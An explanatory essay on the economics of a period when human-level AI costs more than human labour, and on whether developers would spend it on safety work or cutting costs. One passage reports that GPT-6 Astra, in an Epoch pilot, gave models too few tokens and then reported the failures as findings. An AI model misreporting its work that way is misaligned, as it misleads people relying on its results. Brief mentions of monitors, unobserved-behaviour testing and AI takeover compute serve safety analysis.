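# Would developers use the period when human-level AI is expensive to cut its cost or to make it safer?

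## Why a costly first human-level AI might give time for safety work

A human-level AI system can do a given skilled job as well as a competent person. The term applies job by job because AI systems far outdo people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. When such a system first appears for some job, running it may cost more than paying a person. The expensive window is the period when the system exists but costs more than the labour it could replace. Some writers expect this period to give time for safety research, meaning work that makes AI models less likely to cause serious harm or makes such harm easier to detect. Others expect the developer to spend it cutting the system's cost.

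A developer might build a system that does the work of a software engineer but costs $600 an hour, when the engineer costs $120. Few employers would replace their engineers with it. If a rival were six months behind with a similar system, the developer would have to decide how to use its limited chips and researchers during those six months. It could look for dangerous behaviour in the system and work out how to prevent it, or it could try to get the cost below $120 an hour, at which point nearly every firm that employs engineers would become a customer.

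The $600 is invented, but the case is plausible. In *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It'd Cost Them*, Landymore (2026) reports that Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, said computing costs his team far more than its employees do. That reflects heavy use by people who still draw their salaries, so it does not prove that any single task costs more when done by AI than by a person. As for the rival, according to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a mid-2026 commentary, Anthropic had held a strong lead in coding tools, but OpenAI drew roughly level within a couple of months.

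### Training, inference and compute

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. Training builds the model, starting with pre-training, traditionally the largest stage. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, after each prediction. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Inference is running the finished model to do work. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Oxford University researcher Toby Ord compared pre-training to putting an employee through school and university, and inference to the time the employee then spends on the job.

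By default, a language model writes a report in one pass. A reasoning model first writes a long draft, hidden from the user, in which it checks and corrects its work. This often makes the final answer much better, but every word of the draft uses compute, and the model has to write a new draft for each task.

The effect on cost is easiest to see in a piece of accounting from Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Leaving post-training aside, the compute a model uses over its lifetime is roughly

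ND + dNI

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, d the number of times people use the model, and I the number of tokens it generates each time. The first term is pre-training and the second is use. For a model of the GPT-4 class Ord puts N at about a trillion, D at ten trillion and I at a thousand, so use overtakes pre-training after some ten billion answers.

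If the model reasons ten times longer, I rises tenfold and every answer costs ten times as much, but the training cost stays the same. If the developer instead spends ten times as much on pre-training, the standard recipe increases N and D by a factor of about 3.2 each. Every answer then costs about 3.2 times as much, and the developer pays for the rest once, up front. Longer reasoning therefore moves cost from training to use.

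### Ord's argument

By the time Ord's essay appeared in February 2025, staff at leading laboratories had been telling reporters that much larger pre-training runs were bringing disappointing gains, possibly because good text was running out. Scaling up inference still seemed promising. OpenAI had just shown with its first reasoning model, o1, that scores on a hard mathematics test rose as the model used more compute per question. Ord reasoned that if further progress came mainly from using more compute for inference, the economics of the first human-level systems would change.

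On the earlier trend, the first human-level AI systems would have cost much less than human labour. Their developer could have immediately put them to work at a large profit, used the money to rent more chips and run more copies, and repeated the cycle. But each tenfold increase in inference compute may raise the cost of using a system by up to ten times. A few such increases might push the cost above human wages, creating an initial period when human-level systems exist but are too expensive to deploy widely. Researchers could then study their safety, or someone could demonstrate them to world leaders, before they transformed society.

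Suppose, as in the interview, that a transformative model needs 10,000 times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, and developers reach the same ability through extra inference instead. A system that would have cost $1 an hour then costs $10,000 an hour. This uses Ord's estimate, also from the interview, that replacing a tenfold increase in pre-training with extra inference makes each use about ten times as expensive. The rule of thumb in his essay gives a similar figure. It counts each tenfold rise in inference as worth 0.7 of a tenfold rise in pre-training, so matching a tenfold rise in pre-training takes about 27 times the inference. The bigger model would itself have cost 3.2 times as much to run, so each use becomes about 8.5 times as expensive (27 divided by 3.2).

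Besides the high price, Ord sees a benefit in the limited number of copies that could run. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. But if each task needs a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can handle only one per cent as many tasks. Ord's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that a system with hostile aims might then find too little compute in the world to run the copies it would need for a takeover. Adoption would also be more gradual, with new buyers joining as the price fell to $5,000 an hour, then $2,000, then $1,000, whereas a cheap system would reach everyone on its release date. Ord suggested that a six-hour demonstration of superhuman AI to the United Nations General Assembly might be worth paying for even at a million dollars an hour.

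AI may already cost more than a person on some long tasks. In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* used a chart by METR, a group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Ord estimated that OpenAI's o3 model cost about $350 per hour of human work on the longest tasks it could complete half the time, compared with $120 for a software engineer. On shorter tasks, o3's cost fell to $40. He warned that the price data for OpenAI's models were estimates and could be several times too high, and other analysts have drawn much lower figures from METR's data.

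Ord's February argument is tentative. More inference "may" raise the cost, there "may even" be a period when the systems cost more than human wages, and they "could" then be available for study. Ord describes what such a period would make possible but doesn't say how the developer would choose to use it. Elsewhere he is not optimistic, and he told Wiblin he had seen evidence that companies in a race "are ultimately going to cut corners" to win.

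The argument also depends on where developers use the extra inference. Ord gives equal attention to the possibility that they use it in training, as DeepMind did with its Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. Searching through thousands of possible moves made each version of the program stronger but much more expensive to run. DeepMind then trained the next version to reproduce the search's results without searching, a step called distillation, and repeated the cycle. The final program played at roughly the level of a human professional even without search, and far better than any human when it searched. Ord thinks it is unclear whether language models can improve in the same way. If they can, a developer could do the expensive reasoning once, in-house, and outsiders might learn of a new level of ability only when a cheap version goes on sale. That would weaken the case that an expensive period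 gives time for safety work, because developers could use the costly system to generate training data for its cheap replacement.

### Whether hardware or software sets the limit

Moravec raised the issue of cost long before reasoning models existed. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he thought that the largest supercomputers of the day were close to matching the brain's power. He argued that nobody would use them to build human-level AI, because it made no sense to tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to create one artificial person when real people were plentiful and cheap. AI research, in his view, would have to wait for the price to fall.

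Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a claim by Moravec and others that human-level software would follow within about two decades once enough computing power was cheap. They focused on whether the hardware or the software arrives first. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarises the reasoning. If hardware is the limit, researchers build the first human-level AI as soon as they can barely afford to run it, on the largest machine they can get. Little computing power is left for more copies, and growth from then on can go no faster than the supply of hardware. If software is the limit, computers keep improving for years while researchers lack the key ideas. By the time somebody has them, ordinary hardware far exceeds what one human-level AI needs. This surplus, called a "hardware overhang", lets the developer immediately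 run many copies or very fast ones. Sandberg expected this second kind of arrival to be dangerous, with little time to make the systems docile, large advantages for whoever moves first, and incentives to compromise on safety.

Ord's expensive window is a form of the hardware-limited case, but its length is partly the developer's decision. In Sandberg's account, the pace of hardware growth limits progress, and no single AI project controls that pace. Better software can also ease the limit by getting the same work out of fewer chips, and a developer can assign people to improve the software. The bad incentives of the software-limited case can also arise while the system is still expensive, because a rival six months behind is enough to produce them.

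### The contrary expectation

The best-known picture of a leader under that kind of pressure is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario based on forecasts. It follows, largely month by month, an invented company called OpenBrain whose competitors are three to nine months behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues present it as one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

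In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain twice responds to competition by releasing a cheaper model. In late 2026, as others seem to be catching up, it releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1. In July 2027, trailing American companies release systems approaching what OpenBrain had in January, and OpenBrain responds with Agent-3-mini. This model is less capable than OpenBrain's best internal model, but it costs a tenth as much and is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Outside evaluators get access one week before release. OpenBrain releases the model despite their preliminary finding that, with some further training on biological data, it gives alarmingly good help with bioweapons.

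The AI 2027 scenario is weaker evidence about the expensive period than it looks, because its Agent-3 is never more expensive than human labour. Agent-3 is "fast and cheap" from the start, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, and the company holds it back because it is so useful for AI research. Safety work also continues, with an internal team spending months testing Agent-3 and trying to correct it. The scenario does reflect a judgement by informed people, who drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, that a leading developer with rivals close behind will pursue a cheaper product and will not let open safety questions delay it for long. The race continues even after the President sees an early Agent-3 in a briefing, which is the kind of demonstration to leaders that Ord hoped for.

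Ord's claim that there might be time for safety work is technically compatible with Kokotajlo and colleagues' description of a company that has a few months' lead and uses most of it for other work.

### Four uses of an expensive system

The developer with the $600 system has four main things it can do.

The developer can charge a high price for the system. Some customers will pay more than an engineer's wage if the work is urgent or good engineers are scarce, and OpenAI already offers a subscription tier at ten times its ordinary price. Ord calculates that a tenfold price doubles revenue if a fifth of customers accept it and reduces revenue if fewer than a tenth do.

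A developer can use the system in-house, above all for research to make the next model more capable. Whether the system costs more than human engineers matters less here, because finishing the next model a few months sooner may be worth far more than the engineers' pay. Ord worries in particular that a company might use a million times the normal amount of inference on an important task of its own, and nobody outside would know that such ability existed.

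A developer can reduce the cost of running the system without reducing its ability, for example by distilling it into a smaller model or getting more work from each chip. Agent-3-mini does not quite fit this description because it gives up some ability for a lower price, but its commercial purpose is the same.

The developer can instead study the system's safety by testing what it does when it appears to be unobserved, examining its internal workings, and building monitors for the version that will eventually be widely used. At $600 an hour, ten thousand hours of testing costs $6 million, not including the researchers' pay.

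These uses overlap. A developer can have the system do safety research, which is also in-house use, and a cheaper system costs less to test. A company is unlikely to pick only one use, so the important quantities are each use's compute share, meaning the fraction of the developer's compute that goes to it, and its share of the staff.

Those shares depend first on the length of the window, because three weeks and three years allow very different work. The length depends on how far above a human wage the AI's cost starts and how fast that cost falls, a rate that Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to measure in *The Price of Progress*. The shares also depend on what the developer gains from each use of its chips and staff. A close rival changes those gains by making delay more harmful to the developer, unless the rivals can slow down together. Investors may demand revenue sooner than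 safety researchers would like, and the developer may or may not keep a promise it made before the window opened. How much any of this matters depends on what safety researchers could achieve in the time they got. Developers have already had models that were too expensive to offer widely, and there is a record of what they did with them.

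## Estimating how long the system stays too expensive

Two numbers give a rough length for the window. R is the starting ratio of the AI system's cost to a person's cost for the same task, and d is the factor by which the price of a fixed level of ability falls each year. After t years the ratio is R divided by d to the power t. The window closes when that equals 1, which gives

t = ln R / ln d

with t in years and ln the natural logarithm. A system that starts at ten times the human cost, with prices falling tenfold a year, stays too expensive for 12 months. If prices fall fivefold a year instead, it stays too expensive for about 17 months. A system that starts at only three times the human cost takes about 6 months at the tenfold rate.

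For the $600 system and the $120 engineer, R is 5 and the window lasts a little over 8 months at the tenfold rate. Ord's system, at $10,000 an hour, would start at 83 times the engineer's wage but still become cheaper than the engineer within two years, because each tenfold increase in R adds only 12 months to the window.

A rival could reach the same ability before the price comes down, so the last step is to compare t with the developer's lead over its nearest rival. The shorter of the two is how long the developer alone decides what to do with the system.

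### What a finished task costs

Calculating R from the price of a single run can understate it, because the firm also pays for failed runs and for checking the output. Suppose a task takes the engineer five hours, or $600, and one run of the AI system costs $3,000. Based on a single run, R is 5. But if the system succeeds half the time and an engineer needs an hour to check each attempt, the firm pays on average for two runs and two checks for each usable result. That comes to $6,240, so R is about 10.

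Checking also lengthens the window in a way the formula misses, because cheaper computing doesn't reduce the cost of the engineer's hour. The cost of a run has to fall to pW − h, where p is the chance of success, W is the person's cost for the task and h is the cost of one check. In this example, that is $180. Falling from $3,000 to that level would take about 15 months at the tenfold rate, since it is a nearly 17-fold drop. If each check took two and a half hours, the checks alone would cost $600 per finished task, and the window would never close, however cheap the runs became.

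Ord tried to measure this kind of cost with his figure of $350 an hour for o3. METR's time horizon for a model is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Ord divided the cost of reaching this horizon by its length. The lowest rates he found ranged from 40 cents to $40 an hour, but rates rose steeply near the limit of each model's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, the engineer's rate, on two-hour tasks. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially.

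Another analyst, using data from METR's individual runs, reached the opposite conclusion in 2026. For each model, the analyst took the successful runs on tasks close to its horizon, estimated their cost from the tokens used, and divided that by what a person would have cost. Leading models typically cost about 3 per cent as much as a person, with no upward trend from one model to the next. When the analyst capped the AI's spending at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons still doubled about every three months, barely slower than without the cap.

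The two differ mainly over how to calculate hourly cost. Ord takes a budget large enough for the longest tasks a model sometimes completes, which for GPT-5 might take a person four hours, and divides it by a time horizon of under two hours. GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method uses a budget of more than $10. The second analyst estimates that this method inflates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64.

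That objection to Ord's level looks right, but 3 per cent is probably too low. Models complete few of the long tasks, and those they complete are probably the cheap ones. Counting the failed runs, on which o1 and o3 spend heavily, raised the figure for those two models but changed it little for most others. The 3 per cent also leaves out the cost of having a person check the work. An episode of the podcast Justified Posteriors about OpenAI's comparison of models with human experts gives GPT-5's advantage, when people work alongside it, as 39 per cent in speed and 63 per cent in cost. That saving is substantial but far smaller than the roughly thirtyfold one that 3 per cent implies. The episode also puts catastrophic errors at 2.7 per cent, so the person checking has to read the work closely.

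Even after generous corrections, R seems to be below 1 for the software tasks that models can now do. If this trend holds, models will be able to do such tasks cheaply as soon as they can do them at all, so there will be no expensive period. There could still be one if a developer paid for far more inference than usual to reach an ability before it could do so cheaply. R therefore depends partly on how impatient the developer is.

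### Which jobs get a window

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of six leading models at Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Epoch gave the models tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results against the standards it applies to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so few tokens that 22 per cent of the runs gave no answer, and then reported those failures as a key finding about the models.

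Newer models did not change this result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capability index. For these tasks, the period when human-level AI is expensive has not begun, because no human-level system is available at any price.

By contrast, Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues mention no period when the model could make the charts but cost too much to use.

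Wages matter as much as ability. If the system costs $600 an hour, it costs five times as much as the engineer and twenty times as much as a clerk on $30, but less than a lawyer who bills $900. If its cost falls at the tenfold rate, it will stay too expensive for the clerk's job for nearly 16 months, while it is already cheaper than the lawyer. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. Their test tasks deliberately omit government and real estate and cover fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, where the researchers expect the best models to be worth most. A developer could sell to such fields from the first day, while its system was still too expensive for most others.

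### How fast prices fall

Published estimates of d range from below 2 to 900, mostly because analysts have measured different things. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracks the price per token for classes of model, and finds that it halves every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. That makes d about 1.9 and 1.6, so a system that starts at ten times the human wage would take between three and a half and five years to become affordable. But today's economy models are much better than older ones, so the price of a class falls more slowly than the price of a given ability.

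The figure of 900 comes from a 2025 study in which Epoch AI instead held ability fixed and measured how quickly the price per token fell for models matching an earlier model's score. The price fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test, and 40-fold a year for GPT-4's level on PhD-level science questions. The steepest falls were also the most recent, and Epoch was unsure they would last. Price per token can also understate the cost of an answer, because a reasoning model may be cheap per token but use so many tokens that the answer is expensive.

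Pricing the whole job is better. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by their price and found that the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between 2024 and 2025. Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, put the fall at about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) explain in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this estimate comes from finding the cheapest way to reach a given score at successive dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

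Rates of price decline vary widely around the average. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats the Epoch report's example of a 75 per cent score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Reaching that score cost about 30 cents a question with o3 in January 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna in mid-2026, a fall of some 80-fold a year, far faster than the average. On the same test, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year and that of the lowest only 1.7-fold. A new human-level system would be at the top end, where a starting ratio of 10 might fall to 1 in only eight months. But they had so few data on software engineering that their margin of error includes no fall at all, so d is least certain for the engineer in the example.

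One reply to Ord relies on these falling prices. He had argued that developers were now improving models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens the behaviour that succeeded. He thought this helps chiefly by teaching models to make use of longer outputs, which users pay for every time. He also thought the training itself improved models little for the compute it used. On OpenAI's chart for o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At half the slope, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much training.

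Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts that a newly reached ability can be expensive to use but argues that it does not stay expensive. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, a score of about 27 per cent took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, software that an AI could first build for $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI's chart has few points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and because a newer training method more than doubled the slope in smaller experiments.

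In the formula, Ord's argument is about R and the reply is about d, so both can be right. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a whole benchmark had stayed flat or risen while the price of any given score fell sharply, because people kept moving to larger models that reason for longer. Each new level of ability is expensive at first and then becomes cheap. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, concluded from this that testing the newest models thoroughly may cost millions of dollars a year, but that without it people have little warning of which abilities will soon be cheap and widely available.

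However, benchmarks probably overstate the rate. Epoch AI cautions that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere. It also warns that models below some size may be unable to act as strong general agents. A firm replacing an engineer needs a model that is also reliable on work the benchmarks don't cover, so 5 looks like a safer value of d than 13 for whole jobs.

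### How much of the fall is the developer's own doing

All these estimates describe years in which developers were working hard to cut costs. Setting d = 10 in the formula assumes that the developer of a human-level system will also work hard to cut costs, which is the choice to be forecast. It would be circular to argue that developers will cut costs because the window is too short for safety work, when the window is short only because they are cutting costs.

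One option is to start with the part of the fall in cost that comes from better chips, which a developer gets just by buying them. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 did in 2016 and does about 200 times the work, so it does about 37 times as much work per dollar. Over roughly nine years, that is an improvement of about 1.5-fold a year.

Better software also lowers the cost of running a model. To isolate its effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies compete to host these models, so their prices should stay near the cost of running them. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they found that prices still fell about 3-fold a year. Combined with cheaper chips, that makes about 4.5-fold a year, just below the 5- to 10-fold range. Shrinking profit margins may explain the rest, but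 they make the system cheaper for customers without making it cheaper for the developer to run.

The threefold gain from software is itself a mixture. Some of it comes from the developer's own staff, who might, for example, distil the system into a smaller one, and some from rivals and academics whose methods the developer can copy. Gundlach and colleagues' method does not separate them. What can be done is to work out the window at both extremes, with chips alone and with everyone's efforts included:

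| Starting ratio R | Chips alone (d = 1.5) | d = 5 | d = 10 | d = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 months | 8 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 10 | 68 months | 17 months | 12 months | 11 months |
| 100 | 136 months | 34 months | 24 months | 22 months |

With R at 10, a system could stay too expensive for more than five years if its developer did nothing to reduce software costs. A chip shortage could extend this period. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once, using frontier models. If a human-level system needed a hundred times as much memory per agent, the same memory could run only 330,000 to 1.7 million copies worldwide, and competition among buyers would keep the price high.

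The long windows in the table are unlikely because a rival could make human-level AI cheap even if the leader didn't cut its own costs. Suppose a rival reaches the same ability six months after the leader and then cuts its costs tenfold a year. If the rival's system starts at ten times the human wage, as the leader's did, its cost falls to the human wage 18 months after the leader's system first appeared. If the rival has kept up with the general fall in prices and starts at about three times the wage, that happens after only 12 months.

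Rivals are already putting this kind of pressure on prices. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September an open model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on a widely used index, at 30 per cent of the price. Developers also cut their own prices. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic made Fable 5.2 considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. We cannot tell from prices alone how much of such a cut comes from lower running costs and how much from a thinner profit margin.

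### How much of the window the developer has to itself

The leading laboratories are close together. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 points on Epoch's capability index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (Epoch AI, 2026), so a two-point lead amounts to less than two months of progress. The order also depends on the field, and in software engineering Fable 5.1 was ahead by 167 to 164.

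Open-weight models match proprietary ones some months later. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached a score to when an open-weight model with the same score could be downloaded. Several major releases were two to six months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, now the strongest open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December, since no better open model had replaced it. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release. Mozilla estimates a gap of about 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete.

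These figures compare public models, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A developer that kept a human-level system in-house could therefore be further ahead of the open-weight models than the dates suggest. Its lead over another leading laboratory is harder to judge, because that laboratory may have an unreleased model too.

If prices fall tenfold a year, the window is longer than a two-month lead when R is above about 1.5, and longer than a six-month lead when R is above about 3. The $600 system would stay too expensive for about eight months. Going by the public gaps, another leading laboratory would catch up with its developer after perhaps two months, and anyone could download a model as good after two to six months.

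## Comparing what the developer gains from each use of its chips and staff

A developer with a lead of perhaps two months will tend to assign its chips and staff to the work that earns it the most. Cutting costs has the clearest return, and it includes several kinds of work that need different resources.

### How developers cut running costs

The developer distils the system into a smaller one by having it work through many tasks and training the smaller model on the results. Epoch AI notes that the large model's written reasoning can be used as the training data. The smaller model has fewer parameters, so it does less arithmetic for each token. Much of the expense comes from running the large model to produce the examples. At $600 an hour, 100,000 hours of example work costs $60 million.

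A developer can also store the parameters less precisely. A trillion parameters fill two terabytes of memory at 16 bits each but half a terabyte at 4 bits, so the model fits on fewer chips, and the chips spend less time fetching numbers. The rounding causes small errors, so engineers have to find out which parts of the model still work well with rounded parameters.

A large model normally has to read through its parameters again for every token it writes. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, then adds one token of its own. If it accepts each guess with probability a, and the small model makes k guesses at a time, one pass yields on average

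(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens. With four guesses and an acceptance rate of 80 per cent, that is about 3.4 tokens instead of one. The saving shrinks on a busy chip, because checking wrong guesses uses arithmetic that could have served another customer.

Batching means processing many customers' requests together, so one reading of the parameters serves all of them. Memory limits how many requests fit in a batch, because the system must store intermediate results for each customer's text. Software that packs or compresses those results lets more customers share a chip. Newer chips do more work per dollar, though engineers often have to rewrite low-level software to get the full benefit.

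Finally, a developer can train the model to reason more briefly, for instance by giving it less reward for a correct answer that took long reasoning. Halving the length of the reasoning roughly halves the cost of the answer. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

Distillation and shorter reasoning probably need the most compute, because both involve running the system at length and then training. They also need people who know how to train frontier models and who could otherwise work on the next model or on its safety. Batching, lower precision and new chips need little compute, and they need a different kind of engineer. Speculative decoding is closer to this second group, because the drafting model is small and takes little compute to train.

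The market for open-weight models supports this division. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from many companies. The number of companies running models for customers rose from 27 in early 2025 to 90 late that year. Most of the newcomers serve open-weight models that somebody else trained, and they compete by running them faster or more cheaply. Evidently, making a model faster or cheaper to run doesn't require the people who built it.

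### What a cheaper system earns

A developer short of chips can double the work its chips do by halving the compute each task needs. Chips are currently scarce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet full demand, even though the largest cloud companies were expected to spend nearly $700 billion that year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the supply of tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year and demand around tenfold, but warns that the two are hard to compare directly.

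Suppose the system costs $600 an hour to run and the developer charges $700, for a profit of $100. Its staff then halve the running cost to $300, so the chips that used to supply one hour now supply two. If the developer has been turning customers away, it can sell both hours at $700. The chips still cost $600, so the profit rises from $100 to $800. If every customer willing to pay $700 already has the system, the developer can keep its price and make $400 on each hour. Or it can halve the price to $350, and its profit then depends on how many more hours it sells.

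Economists measure that response by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 1.08 or 1.11 for tokens, depending on the method. At 1.1, halving the price multiplies the quantity sold by 2 to the power 1.1, or about 2.14. Each unit sells for half as much, so revenue rises by about 7 per cent. Profit in the example also rises by 7 per cent, from $100 to $107, compared with $400 if the developer leaves the price unchanged.

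Even 7 per cent may be too high an estimate for a developer that has the only human-level system. The elasticity comes from comparing companies that sell the same open-weight model on the same day, so it mostly measures customers switching between sellers of the same product. Some of this switching is automatic, because OpenRouter's software can send requests to cheaper sellers. Demirer and colleagues say the elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller. If it were 0.7, halving the price would raise the quantity sold by 62 per cent and cut revenue by 19 per cent.

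Sales could respond much more to lower prices over a longer period. Firms take time to find uses for cheap AI, and token sales have grown enormously as prices have fallen year after year. The estimates also come from price differences among models that were already cheap, whereas a human-level system would compete with human wages. An employer who pays an engineer $120 an hour has little reason to buy the system at $350 an hour and a strong reason to buy it at $100, so sales could jump by far more than an elasticity of 1.1 implies once the price falls below the wage.

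The jump comes late, however. If the running cost falls tenfold a year, two months of work brings it from $600 to about $410, still more than three times the engineer's wage. A developer with a two-month lead would therefore reach the mass market after its rival had arrived. During the lead, cutting the cost mainly widens the developer's margins and gets more work from the same chips. After that, it brings in customers who would otherwise go to the rival.

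There is some evidence that developers keep much of the saving. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, the price of a proprietary model changed in only 0.9 per cent of weekly observations, compared with 10.5 per cent for open-weight models. New proprietary models also tended to launch at their predecessors' prices, so any savings made during a model's life went to the companies running it. The economist DeLong relays an analysts' estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from about 38 per cent to over 70 per cent within a year, which means the cost of serving each dollar of sales fell from about 62 cents to under 30.

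It is less clear that low prices win customers from rivals. The blogger whoisnnamdi also found an elasticity of almost exactly one on OpenRouter, in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, and called price competition zero-sum. But differences in price explained only 18 per cent of the variation in how many tokens a given model sold. In Demirer and colleagues' data, open-weight models cost 87 per cent less than proprietary models with the same benchmark scores, yet by December 2025 they had only a quarter of the market. Customers moved quickly to better models. The ten most-used models that December accounted for about 60 per cent of use, and none of them had existed in February.

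### Selling at a premium or keeping the system in-house

While chips are scarce, the developer may not need the mass market. Suppose it can supply 50,000 hours of AI work a month, and premium buyers will take all of them at $900 an hour. Cutting the price to attract ordinary employers would then reduce its revenue until it had more capacity. Lower running costs would still help by letting it serve more buyers at $900.

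Buyers pay more for more capable models. Demirer and colleagues found that each extra point on a benchmark index was associated with a price about 4 per cent higher, so a model that scored ten points higher cost nearly 50 per cent more. Programmers used models close to the frontier, while people translating text used much weaker ones. A field's wages were a poor guide to what its users paid. Legal users paid an average of 16 cents per million input tokens, compared with $1.40 for people trying to raise websites in search results. A human-level system that is cheaper than a lawyer might therefore attract fewer legal buyers than lawyers' fees suggest.

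The return on in-house use is harder to measure and may be the largest of all. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, or about $2.7 billion a month. If having the next model a month sooner were worth only a tenth of a month's revenue, a company of that size could spend $270 million on it. At $600 an hour, that buys 450,000 hours of the system's work, about what 225 engineers work in a year. It is uncertain whether those hours would save a month, but the calculation shows how little the system's price might matter to a developer using it for research.

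Anthropic appears to value research this highly. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, the company describes itself as "first and foremost a research lab" and says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity. The economist Gan (2026), who quotes the filing in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, infers that Anthropic sells less compute than customers would buy in order to keep some for research, and so values that compute above the revenue it would bring. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core of the business plan as getting AI to improve AI, and thinks the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails.

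In-house use gives the developer another reason to cut costs, even if it sells nothing. Halving the compute per task lets it run twice as many copies of the system on its own research.

The return on staff time can also be very high. By Gan's reading of the filing, serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, or about $2.4 billion. Engineers who halved that cost would save up to $1.2 billion over six months. A hundred engineers, each paid a million dollars a year, would cost $50 million over the same period.

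Safety research has no comparable entry in the accounts, but it brings in revenue when a release depends on it. Gan reports that Anthropic says it has postponed some releases, and restricted early access to some models, while its safety measures caught up. When a developer holds a model back for that reason, finishing the safety work a month sooner brings an extra month of sales. If the developer would release the model anyway, most of the benefit of the safety work goes to other people.

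### How developers divide their compute

Published figures show roughly how much compute goes to serving customers and how much to everything else, but none separates capability research, which makes the next model more capable, from other research.

| Developer and period | Share not spent on customers | What that share combines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About three quarters | Research, experiments and training |
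| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | Research and training |
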